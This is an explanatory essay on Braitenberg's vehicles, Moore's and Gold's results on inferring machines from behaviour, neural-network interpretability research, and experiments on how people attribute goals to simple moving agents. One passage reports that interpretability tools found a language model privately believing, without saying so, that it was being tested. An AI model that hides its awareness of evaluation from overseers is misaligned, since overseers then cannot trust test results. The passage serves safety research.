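As the vehicles become more complex, their parts do more of what the mental words imply. The point at which a word can be taken seriously depends on what that word normally requires.

Vehicle 3c has four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter. It turns away from hot places but towards light bulbs, which it destroys. Braitenberg says you "cannot help admitting" that it has "a system of VALUES" and even "KNOWLEDGE", presumably because it looks as if the vehicle has worked out that bulbs heat their surroundings.

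Rañó points out in *A Model and Formal Analysis of Braitenberg Vehicles 2 and 3* that Braitenberg did not specify how the four signals combine at the motors. If they simply add, a bulb to the left might produce a turn of 0.2 to the left through the light sensors, while its heat produces a turn of 0.1 to the right, so the vehicle attacks. If the bulb is hotter and its heat produces a turn of 0.3, the vehicle turns away. The vehicle trades turning toward light against turning away from heat at a fixed rate, which is at least part of what having values involves.

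It is less convincing to say that the vehicle "knows" bulbs give off heat. If someone replaced all the bulbs with heatless ones, the vehicle would keep breaking them. Whoever chose the wiring knew about the heat, and nothing the vehicle encounters can change that wiring.

In Vehicle 4, a stronger signal speeds up the motor only to a certain point and then slows it down. For example, the vehicle could have the crossed wires of vehicle 2b, with each wheel's speed equal to the opposite sensor's reading up to 6, and to 12 minus the reading above that. Far from the lamp, with readings of 5 on the left and 3 on the right, it turns left towards the lamp, as 2b would. Closer in, at 9 and 7, the right wheel turns at 12 − 9 = 3 and the left at 12 − 7 = 5, so the vehicle turns right and leaves. It can then circle back, approach and turn away again. The Sussex notes call such behaviour impossible to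 predict without running the vehicle. But vehicle 2b can already be chaotic, so a vehicle can be unpredictable without being as complicated as Vehicle 4 or having a will.

In other Vehicle 4s, a motor does nothing until the signal reaches a threshold, and then it starts abruptly. The Sarah Lawrence notes say that these vehicles seem to ponder their decisions, which tempts us to speak of free will. If the threshold is 6 and the reading slowly rises from 3 to 5.9, an observer sees a long hesitation. Nothing that could count as pondering happens inside the vehicle during that time; the light is just not yet bright enough to start the motor.

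Shaikh and colleagues built a robot that finds sounds using a model of a gecko's ears. In one version, a stage between the ears and the wheels collected several samples of the sound and passed on their average. While that robot "hesitated", it was accumulating evidence about where the sound came from, and different samples could have sent it a different way. "Deciding" describes something that happens in the machine before it turns, though the word sounds grand for taking an average.

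Even the simple vehicles can appear to choose between two lamps, as Grey Walter's tortoise did. According to slides from Dynamic Field Theory, a website on modelling behaviour with dynamical systems, a vehicle that turns towards light has two stable headings when the lamps are far enough apart, one for each lamp, and it settles on one depending on which way it was facing. When the lamps are closer together, the two headings merge into one that points between them.

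The slides call the first case a "selection decision", but note that the vehicle stores it only in its physical state. If somebody pointed the vehicle at the other lamp, it would go there. A person who had chosen one of Loeb's two lighted houses would normally turn back to it after being spun round.

### Memory and selection

Vehicle 5 contains threshold devices, simplified nerve cells that switch on only when they receive enough input. Braitenberg connects them to one another as well as to the motors. A device that needs two inputs acts as "and", and one that needs a single input acts as "or". If two devices keep each other switched on, a brief flash can start them, and they stay on after it ends. Two such vehicles could therefore be in the same place with the same sensor readings and behave differently, because only one of them had detected a flash earlier.

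The simple two-sensor vehicles cannot respond to past events, because their wheel speeds depend only on what their sensors are reading now. Vehicle 5 can literally remember a flash, at least if remembering means that a past event still affects behaviour through something it left behind. The memory can also be outside the vehicle. According to Brown University's notes, Braitenberg suggested that a vehicle could "leave marks in the sand" and read them later. This fits Simon's view that even a person's own memory is part of the environment.

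Vehicle 6 comes about by a rough kind of natural selection. In Shalizi's summary, someone picks up vehicles and copies them carelessly, but cannot copy those that have destroyed themselves or left the laboratory. After many rounds, the survivors contain useful copying mistakes that nobody planned and perhaps nobody understands, so Braitenberg's warning that the vehicles contain only what we put there ourselves no longer applies.

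In *Robustness and plasticity in Drosophila heat avoidance*, researchers evolved a vehicle in practice, using an evolutionary algorithm to produce one that steers away from heat as fruit flies do. They selected for resemblance to flies, whereas Vehicle 6's ancestors only had to survive. The reason a vehicle has its wiring affects what "avoids" means. Vehicle 2a avoids lamps because its designer connected it that way, while a descendant of Vehicle 6 avoids the edge of a table because its ancestors' wiring kept them from falling off.

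### Concepts, foresight and optimism

From Vehicle 7 onwards, the vehicles learn because Braitenberg connects their parts with an imaginary wire called *mnemotrix*, which conducts better the more often the parts at its two ends are active together. In a room where the lamps are hot, the wire between the light sensors and the heat sensors gradually becomes a good conductor, until light alone activates whatever heat would have activated. A vehicle that avoids heat then turns away from a lamp before its heat sensors detect any warmth, while an identical vehicle that has only been around cool lamps does not.

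Vehicle 3c behaved as if it knew something about light bulbs, but this vehicle can much more reasonably be said to know it, because the lamps themselves produced the connection and different lamps would have produced a different one. Shalizi says that one may describe the result as patterns of connections, associations or concepts, "depending on how intentional one wants to be". "Concept" seems generous for a single wire between light and heat, but more reasonable for a large group of connections that responds to many kinds of lamp and affects many kinds of behaviour.

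Later vehicles have built-in ways of representing space and time, and a second imaginary wire, *ergotrix*. This wire conducts in only one direction, and it conducts better after the part at one end has repeatedly been active just before the part at the other. Mnemotrix can record that lightning and thunder go together, while ergotrix can record that the thunder comes second. Shalizi sees in this the philosopher David Hume's account of causation, in which our idea of a cause comes from the habit of expecting one event to follow another.

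With so many connections, activity in one part could spread until everything was on at once. To prevent this, Braitenberg adds a mechanism that raises all the thresholds as total activity increases. Only the most strongly connected group then stays active, until another group replaces it. Braitenberg treats this succession of groups as a train of thought.

Vehicle 13 has foresight. Its predictor uses what the vehicle has learned about sequences to represent what is likely to happen next, and learns from the result. Braitenberg also gives the vehicle strong rules from an evolved ancestor, which can overrule the predictor when survival is at stake. Saying that this vehicle "expects thunder" describes a state that exists before the thunder and can turn out to be wrong. Vehicle 2a had no such state, so calling it a "coward" was a joke. A vehicle that predicted damage from a lamp, and moved away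 because of that prediction, would have one of the things missing from Vehicle 2a's "fear".

Vehicle 14 is optimistic, meaning that its predictions tend to be better than what actually happens. Anyone with access to its predictor could measure this by comparing predictions with outcomes. Braitenberg claims that optimism is self-fulfilling and therefore useful, which Shalizi says proves, if nothing else, that Braitenberg is "a happy man". The claim could be true where persistence helps. A vehicle that expects to find a lamp behind the next obstacle will look there, and will find one more often than a vehicle that has given up. Optimism would be less useful near a hazard such as a cliff edge.

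The psychological words do not all become literal at the same vehicle. Remembering requires only a state that outlasts its cause, which Vehicle 5 has. Expecting requires a state that stands for something still to come, which the vehicles lack until Braitenberg adds the predictor. Love and fear are harder, since many people would say that they have to be felt, and Braitenberg never adds a part for feeling. The blurb for Penguin's *Vehicles* (1986) lists aggression, love, logic and foresight together, without distinguishing them, as things that the vehicles "come to embody".

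Braitenberg uses mental words most literally for the later vehicles, whose behaviour he could also least guarantee. Anyone can calculate what 2b will do beside a lamp, and Rañó has proved theorems about it. Shalizi could not think of any material that behaves like ergotrix, though he thought it would be easy to simulate. To run Vehicle 12, someone would first have to decide how fast its wires learn, how quickly its thresholds rise and how thousands of signals combine. Braitenberg doesn't specify how signals combine even for the four pairs of sensors in 3c.

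## The law of uphill analysis and downhill invention

Braitenberg always explains a vehicle's wiring before its behaviour, so his readers never have to guess what is inside. On page 20 he considers someone who does have to guess, and sets out what he calls the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". It combines several claims:

- Building little machines that do tricks is easy.
- Observing everything they do is easy too, even when they do more than the builder planned.
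- Working out the mechanism from outside is much harder. Strictly speaking, it is impossible without opening the box, because "there are always many different mechanisms with identical behavior".
- Even apart from that, analysis takes longer than invention.
- As a psychological consequence, we tend to overestimate a mechanism's complexity when we analyse it.

Braitenberg's reason for the fourth claim, as quoted on the quotation website Quotewise, is that invention works by deduction and analysis by induction, and "in induction one has to search for the way". Swarthmore College quotes much of the passage.

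The law's claim about overestimation matters more for the attribution of minds than its comparison of difficulty. If that claim is true, people who watch a simple machine will usually think there is more inside it than there is. People often repeat only the comparison, however. *Braitenberg Vehicles* (1998), a page by the author of a vehicle simulator, explains the law as meaning that guessing a structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating it.

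### Two circuits with the same behaviour

Vehicle 2b's wires are crossed, so with the earlier sensor readings of 5 on the left and 3 on the right, its left wheel runs at 3 cm per second and its right wheel at 5.

Another vehicle could have a small calculator between its sensors and its wheels. If L and R are the two readings, the calculator works out their average, m, and half the difference between them, d:

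m = (L + R) / 2

d = (R − L) / 2

It then drives the left wheel at m + d and the right wheel at m − d. With readings of 5 and 3, m is 4 and d is −1, so the wheels again turn at 3 and 5. The speeds match for any readings, because m + d always equals R and m − d always equals L. If the calculator works instantly, the two vehicles will move identically in any room.

Still, only the second vehicle has a component that indicates which side the lamp is on: d is negative when the lamp is to the left and positive when it is to the right. Saying that the vehicle "keeps track of where the lamp is" could therefore describe a component of the second vehicle, but only the movement of the first.

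Braitenberg is therefore right that an observer cannot determine the mechanism from behaviour alone. This often doesn't matter, since someone who only wants to predict where the vehicle will go next can use either circuit. It does matter when the question is about what is inside the vehicle, and questions about minds are often of this kind.

### What experiments on a closed box can reveal

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore published *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, which examines what an experimenter can learn about a closed box by pressing its buttons and watching its output. Moore's machines have a limited number of *states*. A state includes everything about the machine's past that can still affect what it does. A lamp with one push button has two states, on and off, and each press switches it between them.

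The lamp's box could also contain a counter that goes from 0 to 3 and starts again, with the lamp on at odd numbers. That box has four states, but no series of presses would distinguish it from a box with two. Moore showed that machines with the same behaviour have a simplest version, the one with the fewest states. The experimenter may be able to find this simplest version, but cannot tell whether it is the machine in the box.

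Even finding the simplest version can be impossible without some limit on how many states the machine might have. Moore proved that for any machine and any experiment on it, there is another machine that would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in some other experiment. For example, someone who watched for only 59 minutes couldn't distinguish vehicle 2b from one that behaves like 2b for an hour and then like 2a, the coward.

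A limit on the number of states helps, but the experiment may still take a very long time. For example, a keypad lock with ten keys that opens when the last six presses match its code needs only seven states, for zero to six correct digits in a row. But an experimenter who doesn't know the code may have to press keys just over a million times to distinguish the lock from a dummy that never opens, even if each code tried overlaps with the last.

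The lock is also a counterexample to Braitenberg's claim that a machine's full range of behavior is easy to observe. The claim is reasonable for vehicles like 2b, whose wheel speeds depend only on current sensor readings, but much less so for machines with memory. Vehicle 5, for example, could respond to one particular series of flashes and ignore all others.

Moore's strangest result concerns a box whose design the experimenter already knows. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* gives his theorem: there is a machine in which some experiment can distinguish any two states, yet no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. Four states are enough. The box below has a lamp and two buttons, X and Y:

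| State | Lamp | Next state after X | Next state after Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the box starts in state 1. If the experimenter presses X, the lamp comes on, which rules out state 2 but not state 3. States 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, so nothing later can show which of them the box started in. If she presses Y instead, the lamp stays off, which rules out state 3 but not state 2, and states 1 and 2 also lead to the same state. Whichever button she presses first, she loses the evidence the other would have given her.

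*Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both an electron's position and its velocity. An experimenter with two identical boxes in the same state could press X on one and Y on the other, but people who study an animal or another person rarely have a second copy.

### How hard the guessing is

Moore's results are about what an experimenter can find out given enough time. E. Mark Gold showed in 1978 that the time required can be a serious problem even when all the data are already available.

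A notebook might list many series of button presses and whether the lamp was on after each series. It is easy to design a machine that fits the notebook, because the machine can have a separate state for every step of every series. But this machine only copies the notebook, so it gives no basis for predicting the result of a series that isn't in it. To get a smaller machine, the analyst has to decide which of these states are really the same. Each decision can rule out others, and the number of possible groupings grows from 115,975 for ten states to about 52 trillion for twenty.

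Gold proved that finding the smallest machine that fits the data is *NP-hard*, which means that a method that always solved it quickly could also be used to solve a large family of other problems quickly, including many in scheduling and route planning. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later showed that, if none exists, no quick method can even guarantee a machine reasonably close in size to the smallest.

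This result supports Braitenberg's claim that analysis involves a search, but it concerns only the worst cases as machines get larger. Many notebooks are easy to analyse, and the result doesn't show that anyone would have trouble guessing the wiring of a vehicle with two sensors.

Dana Angluin found in 1987 that the problem becomes much easier if the analyst can ask questions instead of working from a fixed notebook. In her method, the analyst can ask what the machine would do after any series of presses. The analyst can also propose a complete machine and ask whether it is right, and if it isn't, receives a series for which it fails.

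The method compares what happens after different series of presses. If two series give different results when followed by the same extra presses, they must have led to different states. Until a test separates them, the analyst treats them as leading to the same state. She proposes a machine on that basis, asks for a series of presses that it gets wrong, uses that example to find states she had wrongly merged, and tries again. Each wrong proposal leads to at least one new state, so if the simplest version of the machine has n states, she makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals. If the examples are not very long, the total number of questions stays manageable even for fairly large machines.

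With the push-button lamp, she would find the lamp off before any presses and on after one, so there are at least two states. After two presses it is off again, which gives her no reason to add a third. Her first proposal would be correct. She would make the same proposal if the box contained the four-state counter, because the method recovers only the simplest version.

Angluin's method needs someone to say whether a proposal is right, which normally nobody can do. An analyst can instead test the proposal on random series of presses. This will probably give her a machine that is right about most series of the kind she tried, but she could easily miss a six-digit code.

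Braitenberg's law is about guessing a structure "just from observation of behavior", so it applies most strongly to people who can only watch. Heider and Simmel's viewers could only watch, since they had no way to block the large triangle and see how it responded. Someone with a vehicle can cover its left sensor. With the readings used earlier, covering it slows the vehicle down if its connections are excitatory and speeds it up if they are inhibitory, and the direction it then turns shows whether the connections cross. An observer who knows that the vehicle is one of Braitenberg's four two-sensor types can therefore identify it in a few seconds.

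### Why overestimation does not follow

Many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, but that is no reason to expect people to overestimate a mechanism's complexity, since some of the alternatives are simpler than the real one and others are more complicated. If the vehicle contains the calculator, a person who guesses that it has two crossed wires has underestimated it. The difficulty of the search is not a reason either, because somebody who gives up can guess too low as easily as too high.

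Braitenberg therefore needs a further fact about observers, and he suggests that our minds find a given degree of complexity harder to analyze than to invent. He seems to mean that we judge how complicated something is by how hard we find it to work out. His example is the Vehicle 4 that seems to ponder its decisions. The explanation is plausible, but it is a psychological hypothesis that Braitenberg did not test.

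Gold's notebook suggests another reason to expect overestimates, though probably a weaker one than Simon's point that observers mistake the complexity of the beach for complexity in the ant. Bulky machines that fit all the data are easy to find and small ones are hard to find, so someone who stops at the first complete explanation will probably have one that is too complicated. But most people don't try to explain everything they see. They say that the vehicle likes light, a short explanation that fits roughly, and ignore the wobbles in its path.

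People can also overestimate a machine's complexity without attributing a mind to it. An engineer might think that vehicle 2a contains a computer and hundreds of parts, none of which feels anything. A child might say that the vehicle is scared without having any idea how many parts it has. This explanation is easy to think of, even if a machine that could really be scared would have to be very complicated. Braitenberg's law is about complexity, so evidence for it is not necessarily evidence that people attribute too many mental states.

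Swarthmore asked its students to test the law with three simulated robots, each running a version of vehicle 2b that could back away when it got stuck. Two carried light bulbs on their backs, which attracted the other robots. Each student had to find three people, let them watch for at least five minutes, and record whether the viewers used words such as "wants" or proposed more elaborate controls than the robots had.

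This exercise is sensible, but it is likely to support Braitenberg's claim whether or not people generally overestimate complexity. A machine as simple as vehicle 2b can hardly be underestimated, so nearly every mistake about its complexity will be an overestimate. A fair test would also include machines that are more complicated than they look. For example, most people would probably underestimate the complexity of a heater that used an elaborate computer just to keep a room at 20 degrees.

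### Opening the box

Braitenberg says that nobody can determine a mechanism "without opening the box". Opening the box is enough for vehicle 2b, since anyone can see the two wires, but it is not always enough. Brown University's notes on the book point out that even someone who has the program or the wiring diagram may find it hard to explain how it produces the behaviour. An engineer may therefore have trouble debugging a mechanism even without having to discover it first, as a neuroscientist does.

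Dawson (2010), in *From Bricks To Brains*, quotes the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky, who held that a full explanation requires knowing how each part works, how it interacts with the parts connected to it, and how all these interactions combine to do what an outside observer sees. Minsky illustrated the gap between the parts and the whole with an imaginary system called Builder, which stacks toy blocks. Someone watching from outside would think Builder knew how to build towers, but inside there are only "a few switches, arranged in various ways to turn each other on and off".

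Minsky concluded that there is no knowledge inside Builder. That conclusion seems hasty, because someone who looks at switches one at a time could miss what they do together. The calculator in the second vehicle is also made of ordinary parts, but one of its signals indicates where the lamp is.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much seeing inside a system helps someone understand it. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a detailed simulation of the 6502, a chip found in early Apple and Atari machines. They could record every one of its roughly 3,500 transistors (tiny electronic switches) while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which gave them better data than any neuroscientist has ever had about a brain.

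In one test, Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing some of them stopped one game but not the other two. These transistors do small, general jobs such as helping to add numbers, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the picture, but this revealed little about what those transistors did. Their methods found real patterns in the data without explaining how the chip processes information.

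Engineers understand the 6502 in terms of logic gates made from transistors, and the adders and memory registers made from those gates. Jonas and Kording's methods did not find these units, even with complete data. The comparison with brains is imperfect, since nobody designed the brain and it may not be made of such distinct units.

### Neural networks

The same is true of today's artificial neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and its *parameters* are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Developers write a training program that adjusts these numbers until the network gives good answers, rather than choosing them by hand. Unlike Moore's experimenter, who had only one copy of a machine and could not look inside it, they can then read every parameter, restart the network from the same state as often as they like, and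 change any part of it.

*Interpretability* research tries to explain what a network does by studying its internal workings. One of its original aims was to reverse-engineer networks, as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable code (testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

By a strict standard, researchers have understood only tiny networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes work at the Alignment Research Center on networks trained to do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network the researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into another with 432 and failed, although a programmer could do the same job in a few lines of code. That network reads ten numbers and has 16 internal units, which takes 16 parameters for the input,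 16 × 16 = 256 for the connections among the units and 16 × 10 = 160 for the output.

For Hilton, an explanation of the network is a way to estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its structure instead of testing it on examples. For the network with 432 parameters, he would consider it a major breakthrough just to match the precision of random trials with the same amount of computation. So observing this network's outputs is currently a better way to estimate how often it is right than analyzing its parameters.

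The largest companies have moved away from full explanation as a main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could measure more directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team used to focus mainly on breaking networks into understandable components and describing how they interact. A complete account of this kind has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

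One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so researchers may learn less from what the models write. That makes looking inside the models more urgent, even if nobody can explain everything there. The change therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic thinks observing behaviour is enough.

One way to do so is to translate a network's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together, one to turn a list of numbers from inside a network into a written description and the other to recover the numbers from the description alone. If the second model succeeds, the description must have preserved much of the information in the numbers.

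The researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model "believed, but did not say" that it was being tested. Here "believed" describes something inside the system, not only its output. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and readers can easily infer more from a readable sentence than the numbers contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. Lindsey considers such tools promising but not yet reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

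Other researchers have recently become more optimistic about understanding the parts. For years, many thought that individual units, or "neurons", were too mixed up to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that the field misread such cases, and that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Part of his evidence is an old image network in which almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

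Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, where they found that short descriptions could predict when a language model's neurons would become active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics that activate this neuron look like a strange mixture, but they make sense if its job is to supply the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

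These findings are compatible with Hilton's. In Minsky's terms, knowing what a neuron does is the first step, and it doesn't explain how millions of neurons combine to produce an answer. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Looking inside a network helps a great deal, and researchers may soon be able to label most of what they find there, but large networks are still hard to analyze.

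### When invention is uphill too

Braitenberg's comparison of invention with analysis is less even than it looks, because the analyst has to explain one particular behaviour, while Braitenberg was free to accept whatever behaviour he got. He connects some wires, watches what happens and then names it. If vehicle 2b had gone round in circles, he could have chosen a name to suit that, such as "dancer".

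Someone who wants a particular behaviour has to search for a mechanism, just as an analyst does, and Gold's theorem applies to this search too. Suppose the notebook contains a customer's requirements instead of observations: the lamp must be on after these series of presses and off after those. Designing the smallest machine that meets the requirements is the same mathematical problem as finding the smallest machine that fits the observations, so it is just as hard. Starting with a mechanism and running it forwards is reliably easier.

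A designer has one advantage over an analyst because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and the designer can use any of them. For example, either crossed wires or the calculator will make a vehicle drive into lamps, but an analyst who wants to know how a particular vehicle works has to find out which it contains.

Even the simple vehicles take some adjustment. According to Brown University's notes, the brightest light in a room might produce too weak a signal to start the motors, and some light sensors give lower readings in brighter light. If a builder used those sensors in vehicle 2b without correcting for this, each wheel would slow down as the light on the opposite side grew stronger, and the vehicle would be the explorer instead of the aggressive one. *Braitenberg Vehicles* describes watching the simulations and tweaking them before making the finished films.

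Animators regularly work towards a behaviour they have chosen in advance. *fog* (Liu and Chilton, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write code for films like Heider and Simmel's. Users can combine a verb such as "chase" with an emotion such as anger. The verb controls where a shape goes, and the emotion changes how it moves, such as by adding a tremor for fear. Liu and Chilton built the system partly because people struggle to describe the animation they have in mind precisely enough for a language model to produce it.

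They also asked three professional animators how they would make a simple shape look emotional. One would make a sad circle droop and flatten, but would make an angry one stiff and send it rattling around the screen. All three said they had to rework positions and paths repeatedly to get them right. An animator who wants a circle to look sad knows what viewers should see, but not which movements will make them see it. Heider had to solve the same problem with cardboard shapes, and he would presumably have found it harder to start with random movements and hope that one shape would look like a bully.

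Training a neural network is also a search for a mechanism that produces a wanted behaviour, but a computer does the searching. Braitenberg took for granted that inventors understand what they build, as someone who builds vehicle 2b by hand knows how it works before it moves. The developers of a neural network still have to analyse it after training to learn how it works.

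## How accurate observers are when the program is known

An experimenter who wrote the program can check observers' descriptions against it. Observers can correctly predict what a machine will do while misunderstanding how it works. Someone who thinks vehicle 2b wants to hit the lamp will correctly expect it to turn if the lamp moves, even if she also imagines that it remembers where the lamp was. Conversely, someone who has seen the two crossed wires may be unable to predict where the vehicle will be in a minute, because its path can be chaotic.

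In most experiments, researchers ask people to name a goal or a state and count the answer as correct if it matches a label in the program. This measures neither kind of success directly. The significance of a correct answer depends on what the label stands for inside the machine, and some programs contain nothing like a goal.

### A chair that moves at random

In the wolfpack displays, viewers saw a hunt among darts that moved at random. People can make the same mistake about a moving chair. Terada, Shamoto and colleagues (*Intentional Artifacts*, 2007) fitted an aluminium chair with two motorised wheels and left people alone in a room with it. The chair made a random sequence of simple movements, such as going forwards, backwards and turning, each lasting one or two seconds. In one condition, it started a new movement every five seconds. In the other, it made the same movements in the same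 order, but started each movement half a second after a camera detected that the person had moved. Every participant experienced both conditions.

When the chair moved every five seconds, people said its movements felt random, but 44% still said the movements had a purpose. When the chair responded to the person, 75% said so. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.073), but the timing significantly affected whether people explained the chair by physics, its design or its intentions. Yamaguchi, Terada and Ito (2008) also found that a chair's reactive movements affected what people attributed to it and how they behaved. Ueda and Fukuda (2007), in *Interaction with a moving robot influences animacy perception*, found that a robot seemed more alive the less randomly it moved.

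Some people said that the responsive chair came towards them, and others that it ran away so that they could not sit on it. They were right that it was responding to them, but wrong about how. The program detected only that something had moved, and then made the next movement in a fixed sequence, whatever the person was doing. Someone who expects the chair to flee will therefore sometimes see it roll towards her. Her mistake is understandable, because almost any movement of the chair spoils an attempt to sit down, so it seems to refuse whichever way it goes.

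The 44% is harder to interpret because these people knew that somebody had built a motorised chair and put them in a room with it. They could reasonably have meant that its movements served some purpose of the researchers, in which case they were right.

### Triangles with six numbers

Pantelis and Feldman (2010), in *Exploring the mental space of autonomous intentional agents*, used agents inspired by Braitenberg. Each agent is a small triangle that accelerates towards or away from its nearest neighbour. Six numbers, one for each of six distance ranges, set the direction and strength of the acceleration. For example, a triangle with a positive number at long range and a negative one at short range approaches its neighbour and then veers off. Pantelis and Feldman gave 12 triangles random numbers and released a few at a time for 15 seconds, but could not predict what would happen.

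Eight students each watched 220 scenes containing three red triangles, three blue ones and a white one. After each scene, they said whether the white triangle had behaved more like the reds or the blues. Pantelis and Feldman used the answers to map the triangles, placing those that viewers judged similar close together. One axis of the map correlated strongly (r = −0.80) with one of the six numbers, the one that controls how a triangle reacts to a neighbour between 10 and 17.5 body lengths away.

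In a second experiment, seven other students steered one figure themselves, and the same number again correlated with an axis of the map, though less strongly (r = −0.62). The triangles spent more time at several other distances than at this one, so the viewers had noticed a feature of the program from its effects and were not just judging what they saw most often.

Seven more students then rated the triangles from "most hostile" to "most friendly". Those rated most hostile tended to accelerate towards a neighbour at that middle distance. The ratings also fitted the map well (r = −0.77), but Pantelis and Feldman had rotated the map to fit the ratings as closely as possible, which inflated this figure. They also supplied the scale, so the ratings do not show that viewers would have chosen the word "hostile" themselves. All three experiments used the same 12 triangles, and a different set might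 have made another distance important.

Calling a triangle "hostile" helps a viewer predict its movements up to a point. She can expect it to close in on a neighbour ten or fifteen body lengths away. She would be wrong to expect it to pursue a particular enemy, because it has no memory of earlier neighbours and reacts to whichever triangle is nearest. In this program, "hostile" describes a pattern of movement that one number helps to produce, much as "aggressive" describes a pattern in the movement of vehicle 2b.

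The other five numbers had no statistically reliable relation to the map in either experiment. So the viewers' judgments reflected only part of the mechanism, although a map with two axes could not have displayed six independent numbers.

### Children and a robot they can program

In *Does it "want" or "was it programmed to..."?*, Levy and Mioduser (2007) followed six Israeli kindergarten children, aged about five and a half to six, through five sessions with a Lego robot. The children programmed the robot in some tasks and described what it did in others that the researchers had prepared.

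The simplest of these programs made the robot go forward when its sensor saw light and stay put when it saw dark, so it followed a torch out of a cave. In the next task, the robot stood on a sheet of white paper on a dark rug. It went forward on white and turned left on dark, so it travelled round the edge of the paper. Later programs added a touch sensor that responded when someone put a hat on the robot.

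Levy and Mioduser classified what the children said before an adult helped them. The table counts children who described the robot in technical terms (such as "he sensed the light"), in psychological terms (such as "he's searching") or in a mixture of the two. Some recordings or answers are missing.

| The robot's program | Technical | Mixed | Psychological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a rule (follow the torch) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
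| One rule (travel round the paper) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Two independent rules | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two connected rules | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Most of the children described the torch-following robot as a machine, but all of them used at least some psychological language once it had a complete rule. One girl, Naomi, explained that it was always looking at the white paper and "doesn't want to see the rug". Her explanation fits what the robot does near the edge, but it would be a poor guide if someone put the robot in the middle of the rug. There the robot would keep turning left for as long as its sensor detected dark, whereas a robot that wanted the paper would look for it.

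Two weeks later, Naomi watched the robot on a large chessboard and said that it wanted to be on the black squares and never on the white ones. When the interviewer asked what it did on each colour and what changed when it wore a hat, Naomi answered that it turned on the white squares, went backwards and forwards on the black ones, and drove straight ahead on either colour with the hat on. The program made it turn right on white, go backwards on black, and go forward with the hat on. Naomi had talked about what the robot wanted even though she could describe nearly the whole program.

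Levy and Mioduser suggest that children use psychological language when there are too many rules for them to track separately, because a single "wants" can summarise several. When an adult asked about conditions or actions that a child had left out, 19 of the 22 resulting descriptions were purely technical and none was purely psychological. However, the natural answer to a question such as "What does he do on the white?" is a movement, so a technical answer may reflect the wording of the question more than how the child thinks of the robot.

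Purely psychological descriptions also became rarer after the second task, although the programs became more complicated. Levy and Mioduser attribute this to the children's growing experience of programming. That is plausible, but all the children did the tasks in the same order, so the study cannot separate the effect of experience from that of the programs. The pattern itself is also tentative, because the study included only six children.

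### Inverse planning

*Inverse planning* is a mathematical account of how an observer might infer an agent's goal from its movements, by finding the goal that would make those movements a sensible plan. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, start with a model of how an agent with a given goal would probably act, then use it to infer the goal from the actions. In a fuller account, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) propose that observers expect agents to plan approximately rationally. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extend the method to infer together what an agent wants, believes and can perceive. These inferences depend on each other, since a person who walks past a café may dislike it or may not have seen it.

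Bayes' rule does the reversing:

P(goal | movement) = P(movement | goal) × P(goal) / P(movement)

The left side is the probability of a goal after the observer has seen the movement. P(movement | goal) is how probable the movement would be if the agent had that goal, and P(goal) is how probable the observer thought the goal was before seeing the movement. To get P(movement), the observer multiplies these two numbers for each explanation she is considering and adds the results.

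Suppose a dot is in a corridor with a lamp at the left end and a door at the right. The observer thinks the dot is equally likely to want the lamp or the door, and that it will step towards its goal 80% of the time. The dot takes ten steps, six to the left and four to the right. If it wants the lamp, the probability of this exact series of steps is 0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 0.00042. If it wants the door, the probability is 0.8⁴ × 0.2⁶, or about 0.000026. The steps are 16 times as likely if the dot wants the lamp, so the observer is now 94% sure that it does.

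But the dot may have no goal and choose each step by tossing a coin. The probability of the same series is then 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, which is more than twice as high as if the dot wanted the lamp. An observer who began by giving all three explanations equal probability would reach a very different conclusion:

| Explanation | Probability of these steps | Conclusion without "no goal" | Conclusion with "no goal" |
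|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the lamp | 0.00042 | 94% | 29% |
| It wants the door | 0.000026 | 6% | 2% |
| It has no goal | 0.00098 | not considered | 69% |

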